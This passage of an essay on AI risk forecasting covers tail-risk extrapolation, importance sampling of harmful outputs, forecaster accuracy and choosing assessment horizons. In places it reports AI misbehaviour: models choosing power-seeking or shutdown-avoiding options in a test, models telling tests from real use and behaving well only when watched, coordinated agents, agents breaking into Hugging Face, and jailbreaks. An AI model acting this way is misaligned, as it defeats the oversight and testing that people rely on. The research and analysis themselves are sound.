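| Average miss, behaviour frequency (misuse) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average miss, aggregate risk (misuse) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Average miss, behaviour frequency (misaligned actions) | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal fit does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the riskiest ones. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line through the top ten tends to overestimate risk, at least in these tests.

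The last row comes from a test of misaligned behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and used them when asking a Claude model multiple-choice questions. Each question had two options, one of which had the model seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The results may not carry over to open-ended work, where the model isn't offered a bad option to choose.

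None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, although Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. Any error in the slope of the line matters more the further the line extends.

### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Measuring p directly takes a huge number of answers. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed wording, which ignores every other way of giving the same harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer that takes less computation.

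In the first test, five models with downloadable weights received 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to bypass their safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer when each model gave only its most predictable answer, and when it gave 10,000 varied answers.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
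| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In smaller samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per request it had done so for more of them. A company looking for the safer of the two could therefore pick a different model depending on how many answers it sampled per request. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks also had substantially different estimated failure rates, and a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures.

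To reduce the number of answers needed, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect k answers from it, and correct for the alteration:

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is one in 10,000. The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that can recognise a harmful answer.

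The estimated probability of a harmful answer also varied greatly with a request's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a factor of 300 million. Testing a single wording therefore reveals little about a request's overall risk.

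Estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst-query risk in the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. A random split would also put versions of nearly every request in both groups, leaving few really new requests in the second.

Other researchers, including Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages by dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches the next, then the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. They estimated the probability of extremely long, wasteful answers with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as open-weight models. But their prompts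 came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

An assessor should choose among such methods based on which errors do more harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested small models on events with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The less biased method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted far more, as they would for a catastrophe.

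### Why the forecasts miss

The line through the top ten scores gave less accurate forecasts for messages from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. The models varied widely in size, but larger ones were not consistently easier to forecast.

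At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. These figures overstate the usual error because they come from each model's worst case and from test sets of only 44 prompts. With test sets of 5,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five quantities that Schwarzer and Niekum measured on WildChat, including one based on offensive words. Because the method can err in either direction, an assessor can't correct it by multiplying every forecast by a standard safety factor.

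Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three main parts, plus a remainder that is small for some distributions but not for others:

forecast − true score = noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

The noise comes from which queries happen to end up in the test set. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores, the noise makes the forecast slightly too high on average, and it would do so even if the true tail were perfectly straight.

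Curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too low if the true scores bend upwards beyond the range of the test, because the line then runs below them, and too high if they level off. Fitting the line to more than ten scores can reduce the noise, but the fit then covers a longer stretch of the tail, so curvature can cause a larger error.

A prompt missing from the test set can cause a much larger underestimate. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. The line is then fitted only to the common prompts. Fitting a better curve wouldn't solve this, because the common prompts may contain almost no information about how the model responds to the rare ones.

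Small trials with real users can also miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores. A trial group can therefore closely resemble the public overall without including the people whose requests carry most of the risk.

### Training a model to fail predictably

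Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. If this works, a test of the same size will give more accurate forecasts.

Their main experiment was a game in which a language model must never reveal a password, while users try to trick it into revealing it. The most effective attacks made up only 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on average. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before training and less than 2 after. Training the model only to leak less often cut the squared error by less than a factor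 of 6.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which were common in only about 0.15% of the layouts. The new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well. The new training had a clear advantage only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts statistically. It then cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

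Training could also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the parts of each adjustment that would raise a risk score. They also checked whether the trained models had learned to delay the leak until later in their replies, where the risk score wouldn't reflect it. In 8,064 longer replies, an untrained model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did.

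The results on real prompts are weaker. The first attempts made models give useless replies, mostly strings of asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts as evidence. A gentler version cut the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The largest model trained this way so far had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't be relied on for kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet.

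### Changing inputs, attackers, agents and events outside the model

Forecasts of this kind usually treat future queries as random draws from the same pool as the test queries. But people change how they use a model as it gains new abilities and they discover what it can do. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested with only the mildest type of prompt in the password game, the typical forecast error grew from a factor of about 57 to more than 5,000.

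A forecast for a given number of uses can be much less trustworthy when those uses are spread over a longer period. The next billion uses will probably resemble last week's traffic if they happen within ten days, but they may include applications that don't exist yet if they take three years.

Attackers don't draw their queries at random either. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker can reword a failed request, keep whatever works and try again. If a query succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who then publishes the wording could quickly turn a one-in-a-hundred-million prompt into a common one.

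The aggregate risk formula assumes that every answer is independent, but agents' actions can depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of joining an attack. If they decide independently, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one joins and practically no chance that they all do. If they all make the same decision, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all 1,000 attack together. The expected number of attackers is the same in both cases, but only the second could produce an attack like the one on Hugging Face in section 6.

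Researchers have begun to extend the tests to agents. OpenAI simulated 120,000 sessions in which its employees used coding agents, using another AI model to imitate the responses of files and tools. An AI model that tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones did no better than chance. This is progress in testing individual agents, but it doesn't show what thousands of agents would do if they could communicate.

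Finally, a harmful answer leads to catastrophe only if somebody acts on it, obtains what they need and avoids being stopped. These methods can help estimate how often models misbehave and some safeguards fail, but not K from section 6, the chance that an unstopped attempt ends in catastrophe. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that 100 harmful attempts a year will get past every safeguard. The yearly risk is 0.01% if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe, but nearly 10% if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. More test queries can't show which chance is right, because the remaining steps happen outside the model.

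## The case for short windows, and how well people forecast over long ones

The main argument for a short window is that it leaves less to guess, because longer forecasts depend more on AI systems that nobody has built and on people who haven't used them yet. Supporters also argue that speculation about distant disasters takes attention and money from present harms, that officials can act only on what is near, and that frequent reviews will catch a growing danger in time.

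### How forecasts get worse with distance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades scoring the political and economic predictions of 284 experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Long-range forecasts hold up better on some subjects than on others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

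AI changes much faster than borders do, but forecasters have still done fairly well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predicted benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters did worst on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skills and, of the tests discussed, is the most relevant to catastrophic misuse.

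Forecasts over two or three years were less accurate. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (section 2) included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

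The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. An assessor therefore can't correct for forecasters' errors by assuming that progress will always be faster than forecast. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so this result doesn't show that extending a trend works for a hazard that may suddenly accelerate.

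More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

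In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step of the proof was valid.

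The panel's question is still formally open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore put the chance at 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The 2030 forecast is the fair test of the panel. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so this case alone doesn't prove the panel wrong, but the error is in the same direction as the tournament's.

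The panel's forecast for METR's task-length measure looked too low even sooner. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days of the survey opening, the measure had risen by more than four fifths of the gain the experts expected over eight months.

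These results weaken the case for short windows as well as for trusting long ones. If experts can misjudge AI over eight months, a two-year assessment may also be badly wrong. A shorter window leaves fewer things to forecast, but the assessor still needs a wide range of estimates for them.

Accuracy over a few years also can't settle whose view of the long run to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt, in which 22 people who disagreed looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In this method, short-range forecasts are useful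 as evidence about a longer risk, not as a replacement for it.

Direct evidence on long forecasts builds up slowly because questions with the longest horizons are the last to get answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 111 questions from a set commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers.

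### AI's changing rank by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Unlike the surveys in section 2, the 2022 tournament collected probabilities from the same people for the same event over several windows. Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

| Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
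|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Causes not due to humans | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

AI ranks last of the three over the shortest window and first over the other two. Severity is the same in every cell, so a ranking by expected loss would change in the same way. An official who used these estimates and looked only as far as 2030 would rank AI below asteroids and other natural causes.

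Whether a longer window changes the order of the risks can depend on the threshold of harm. At a lower threshold, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons a likelier cause than AI at every date. But their estimate for nuclear weapons was fifty times their estimate for AI by 2030 (0.50% against 0.01%) and less than twice as high by 2100 (4% against 2.13%).

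The domain experts were far more worried. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The 3% estimate for extinction this century, cited in section 2, also came from this group.

We can check whether such answers make sense together by using section 3's conversion to calculate an average yearly chance for each period, given no catastrophe before it. The table shows these yearly chances for the tournament and for the expert panel's answers of May and June 2026, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel used the same 10% threshold but gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

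| Forecasters | Up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% a year | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The first three rows rise and then fall. We would expect a rise if AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but this one is gentle. If the yearly chance grew steadily until 2050, the superforecasters' answers would fit growth of about 23% a year and the domain experts' about 12%. In section 6, by contrast, the hazard rate grew fourfold or tenfold a year when misbehaviour stayed flat. The forecasters must have expected something to offset most of that growth, or a later start, or a rapid rise that soon levels off.

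The fall after 2050 is also reasonable, even for a forecaster who thinks the underlying danger never changes, because surviving for decades would be evidence of safety. Suppose the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI carries a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance that it carries none. The estimate for the first year is 0.3%. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the dangerous case looks much less likely, and the estimate for the next year is only 0.07%.

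The panel's estimates for rapid progress are harder to explain. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans by the end of 2030, so systems are weaker in most of the years before then than in any year after. Yet the estimated yearly risk is almost the same in both periods. Panel members may think the transition itself is unusually dangerous, and many wrote that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They may also have picked round numbers, since the three medians were 1%, 5% and 10%.

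These paths may not match any actual forecaster's beliefs, because the medians for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people. They still show that extending a short-window forecast over a longer period can be badly misleading. Applying the superforecasters' yearly chance up to 2030 to the rest of the century gives about a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but their own forecast for 2100 was more than twenty times as high.

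Survey answers may also depend on what people see before they reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%.

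Combining the panel's two scenarios into one risk estimate would require a probability for each, which the panel's 2025 results don't provide. The results of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow are forecasts of the share of the panel that would choose each scenario in 2030. A person could be nearly certain that 23% would choose "rapid", so that figure isn't the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first described the answers as probabilities, and the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

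### The British assessment that stopped at 2025

In October 2023 British officials published two papers on AI that used different time windows. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covers about two years. It stops there for reasons that sum up the case for short windows: AI was changing quickly, experts disagreed about how to measure it, and it could do too many different things for its effects to be easy to assess. The paper also excludes military uses and covers only "key risks", which do not include loss of control.

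Three years later, we can check most of its main judgements.

| Judgement in October 2023 | By the end of 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development is unlikely to slow | right | still right |
| Open models are highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones | right | still right, with a lag of some months |
| AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking | right, but only just | overtaken |
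| Digital risks such as fraud and cyberattacks are the likeliest and most damaging | plausible | plausible |
| Political risks will become as significant as digital ones | no agreed measure | no agreed measure |
| Physical supply chains will still hinder sophisticated attacks planned with AI | no publicly known counterexample | a short quiet record, which proves little |

The judgement on hacking nearly proved wrong before its window closed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Seven months after the window closed, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing the attack.

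The evidence on digital crime is less direct. Losses reported to the FBI from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but that total doesn't separate crimes that used AI from those that didn't. On political risks, respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey ranked misinformation above cyber insecurity over a two-year horizon. This fits the British judgement but doesn't measure the harm.

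The short-window assessment did well on its own terms, partly because its wording was cautious. Officials wrote that AI had "the potential to enhance" terrorist capabilities, which hardly any outcome could contradict. They also said that unforeseen threats would almost certainly emerge, which is true but gives planners nothing specific to prepare for.

The companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, looks ahead to 2030. It says the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. It also lists abilities that future systems might acquire, including telling whether they were in testing or in real use, and cooperating with other AI systems. By 2026 models had shown both abilities (see section 6).

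The longer paper therefore named two important developments that the shorter one left out. But it gave no probability or date for either, so a minister could not have used it to rank them against fraud. Given what they knew, the officials sensibly used scenarios for 2030 and probability judgements for 2025. Readers may still mistake the 2025 list for the whole risk, because its dates and probabilities make it look more definite.

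### Present harms and distant ones

A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes.

Expected-loss calculations give this complaint some force. An official who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill 8 billion people this century has to count 8 million expected deaths, or 80,000 a year. At 1 in 100,000, the figure is 800 a year. As section 3 showed, a few years without a catastrophe aren't enough to determine which guess is closer. Funding for people whom AI systems are already harming may then depend on a number that nobody can check.

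Leaving out the distant risk amounts to guessing that it is zero, and nobody has evidence for that either. An official can limit the influence of a speculative number in other ways, such as setting aside a fixed part of the budget for severe risks and ranking the other risks separately.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. These results suggest that public concern isn't a fixed sum, which counters the claim about attention but not the one about money, because a government can't spend the same pound on two risks.

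Some spending addresses both current and later AI risks. The UK government suggested in 2023 that work on the risks of existing AI would probably be good preparation for some later ones. Better security at an AI company, for instance, protects customers from ordinary theft and makes a dangerous model harder to steal.

Decisions about where to spend more also depend on more than the size of a risk. The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe this century was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. Hadshar suggests they may have thought that governments and others were spending too little on AI risk.

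### Waiting for a warning

Short assessment windows fit officials' annual budgets and short terms of office, but they can exclude later harms that somebody has to act on within the window. For example, once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. If serious misuse comes years later, a two-year assessment may miss it, even though the decision that permits it falls in the first week.

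Governments can sometimes act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released the models but could still cut off access because it ran them on computers it controlled. Restrictions before release may take longer. The expert panel's median forecast was a 25% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would block a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

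Frequent review is probably the best practical argument for short windows. An assessor who looks two years ahead every six months never has to forecast 2035 in 2026, and can use new evidence each time. But this protects people only if warnings come early enough to put a protective measure in place before the harm occurs.

Risk B from section 5 has a yearly chance that starts at 0.01% and doubles every year, reaching 0.16% in year five. Suppose reviewers notice the growth and choose a perfect remedy at the end of that year.

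| Lead time of the remedy | Chance that the event happens before the remedy works |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 9.9% |

Every extra year roughly doubles the total risk. Reviewing more often helps by bringing the decision forward, but six-monthly meetings can't shorten a remedy that takes five years to build. (Section 9 turns this into a rule for choosing the window.)

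Risk B almost certainly won't have happened by the time of the review, so the reviewers would have to look for warning signs in tests, near misses or changes in use. Those signs can change faster than the reviewers meet, as the panel's forecast of task lengths did in April and May 2026. Some may even fade as the danger grows, if models learn to behave well only when they suspect they are being tested.

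People can learn from the first event only if they survive it. A company whose AI agent wipes a database can restore a backup and change the agent's permissions, but after a permanent loss of control, there would be no later review in which to apply what was learned.

A smaller disaster might come first and prompt people to act, as some members of the expert panel expected. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event did happen by then, the chance that it would happen by 2031 was one in four. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year.

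We can compare that 3% with the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If such disasters arrive at steady rates, the chance that the first one is a catastrophe is the ratio of the two rates. That ratio is about 1 in 14 with the panel's figure for rapid progress and about 1 in 170 with its figure for slow progress. The calculation is crude because it mixes medians from different questions and treats a catastrophe as a single event. On these figures an earlier warning is likely, but a 1 in 14 chance of getting none is large when a tenth of humanity could die. A warning also helps only if governments complete their response in time.

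### How the stated period changes people's reactions

People can make different decisions about the same risk when it is stated over a longer period. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some people the risk of a single car trip, about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. They told others the equivalent risk over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, about 1% for death and 33% for a disabling injury.

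| Response | Told the risk per trip | Told the risk per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to wear a seat belt more often | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring protection | 54% | 78% |

The answers concerned intentions, and people who say they will wear a seat belt don't always do so.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect for floods in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*. People who read about the thirty-year risk of a flood perceived more danger than those who read about the one-year risk. A 1% yearly chance is the same risk as a 26% chance over thirty years, as section 3 showed, but most people don't do the conversion in their heads.

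Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad bracketing for low probability events*, tested whether stating a risk over a longer period still makes people more willing to insure when they have money at stake and decide repeatedly. Across six experiments it did, and the effect didn't fade with experience. Very long periods raised willingness less than their large percentages would suggest, because people became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

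These experiments don't show which reaction is correct. A government could use a thirty-year figure to frighten people into buying bad insurance, or a one-day figure to make a dangerous factory sound safe. If the yearly chance of an AI disaster is rising, a reader can't calculate the thirty-year risk from the one-year figure alone.

### Discounting later harms

A defender of short windows could also say that later harms count for less. At section 3's discount rate of 3% a year, a loss fifty years away has 23% of the weight of the same loss today, but one ten years away still has 74%.

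It makes sense to discount future money because a pound invested now will be worth more later, and because an extra pound will matter less to people if they grow richer. Neither reason obviously applies to a death. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later. The British Treasury has long taken a middle course, discounting at a standard rate of 3.5% a year but at 1.5% for effects on health and life.

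Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of life-saving and other nonmonetary effects*, showed that discounting money but not lives can justify postponing a health programme indefinitely. Suppose the programme will always save one life for every £10,000. By investing the money at 3% for a year first, the government could save 3% more lives, and the same reasoning applies again every year after that. This is a serious problem for programmes that a government can postpone, such as vaccination schemes or road repairs. It is less serious for a safeguard that must be in place before a catastrophe, because the chance to prevent that catastrophe may not come again.

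The dispute hardly matters over ten years. In section 5's comparison, discounting at 3% lowers risk A's ten-year expected loss from 0.50 to 0.43 and risk B's from about 10 to about 8. Discounting reduces risk B more because most of its danger comes late, but risk B remains far larger. Uncertainty about the probabilities is much greater than the effect of discounting. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'.

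Discounting removes much of the expected loss over a century, but it doesn't justify ending an assessment after a few years. If every AI catastrophe would be equally severe, and the tournament experts' 12% risk is spread evenly within each of their three periods, discounting at 3% a year from 2022 cuts the expected loss by about three fifths. About 93% of the remaining loss falls after 2030, or about 99% using the superforecasters' estimates.

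## Choosing a horizon for AI risk decisions

An assessor can choose a time window by working backwards from the decision that the assessment will inform. The window should last at least as long as the review interval plus the lead time of the remedy. The review interval is the time until the next assessment, and the lead time is how long a protective measure takes to start working after somebody decides on it. If the decision binds people for longer than that, the window should cover the whole period for which it binds:

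H ≥ max(R + L, D)

Here H is the window, R the review interval, L the lead time and D the duration of the decision, all in the same unit of time.

### Why the window has to outlast the lead time

Suppose officials review risk B from section 5 once a year, and the only remedy takes three years to build. At the end of year five, the event has a 2.2% chance of happening in the next three years, and nothing officials order now can reduce it. If they order the remedy now, it will protect people from the start of year nine. Waiting for the next review would delay that protection by a year and expose people to all of year nine's risk, which is 2.6%.

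A three-year window leaves out year nine. Officials using it would see a 2.2% risk and an expensive remedy that did nothing to reduce that risk within the window, and they would reach the same conclusion at every later review. The shortest window that includes the full effect of waiting a year is four years, which is the one-year review interval plus the three-year lead time.

If the officials' evidence is out of date, the review interval should include that delay. A panel that meets every six months and relies on four-month-old data can take ten months to notice a change.

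A four-year window is long enough for deciding whether to act now or wait a year, but too short for deciding whether a large programme is worth its price, because most of the benefit comes after the four years. D therefore includes the years the programme will operate and the years in which a mistake will keep doing harm because nobody can undo it.

Review intervals are easier to find than lead times for safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes one lead time. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching the combined ability of all outside participants in its bug bounty programme to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It planned to take until January 2027 but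 finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. Anthropic chose the goal and already had a technical approach in mind, so other safeguards may well take longer.

Laws take longer to come into effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were set to start later.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria, which require a catastrophic outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Whether people can remedy a harm depends partly on how fast it develops. A vaccine that takes a year to produce could stop a slow epidemic but not a fast one. An assessor who counts on a remedy should therefore state how long it would take.

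### Safety standards in other industries

Regulators in other industries usually set limits per unit of time or use. Converting four well-known figures to a thirty-year period shows how much they differ.

| Field | Limit or benchmark | Chance over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 0.009% for an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |
| US nuclear reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 0.3% for one reactor |
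| Dutch dikes, as of 2013 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.3% for one dike |
| European insurers, loss exceeding capital | 1 in 200 over one year | 14% for one insurer |

The aviation figure applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces it to American guidance from 1988. A limit per flight-hour is practical because designers can't know how many planes airlines will buy or how much they will fly them.

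AI developers have the same problem, and a limit per use would solve it in the same way. But aviation's limit would be far too lax for a popular chatbot, which could reach a billion uses in ten days (see section 7). Uses also vary more than flight-hours, since one might be a request for a recipe and another a week of an agent's work on a company's network. Regulators who set a limit per use would therefore also need to limit the total risk across all uses.

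Nuclear regulators measure risk per year because a reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment. Ziosi and colleagues report that in Britain, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Yearly rates are also easy to add up across a country or the world. If 400 reactors each just met the American benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

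The developer of an AI system may change its model, tools and safeguards several times within a year. A yearly rate still makes sense if the assessor says which year it describes.

The dike figure comes from Rootzén and Katz. Since 2017, Dutch law has instead set a maximum flood probability for each stretch of dike. A yearly limit suits dikes in a stable climate because it treats old and new dikes alike. In a changing climate, Rootzén and Katz prefer to state how long a dike will be in service and its total chance of flooding in that time. Their design life level is based on this approach. They considered adjusting the limit every year, but thought this would be impractical for many structures because it would be like redrawing the flood plain annually. Their reasoning also applies to measures against AI harms that take years to build, such as a hardened power grid, but not to a filter that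 a company can retune in a week.

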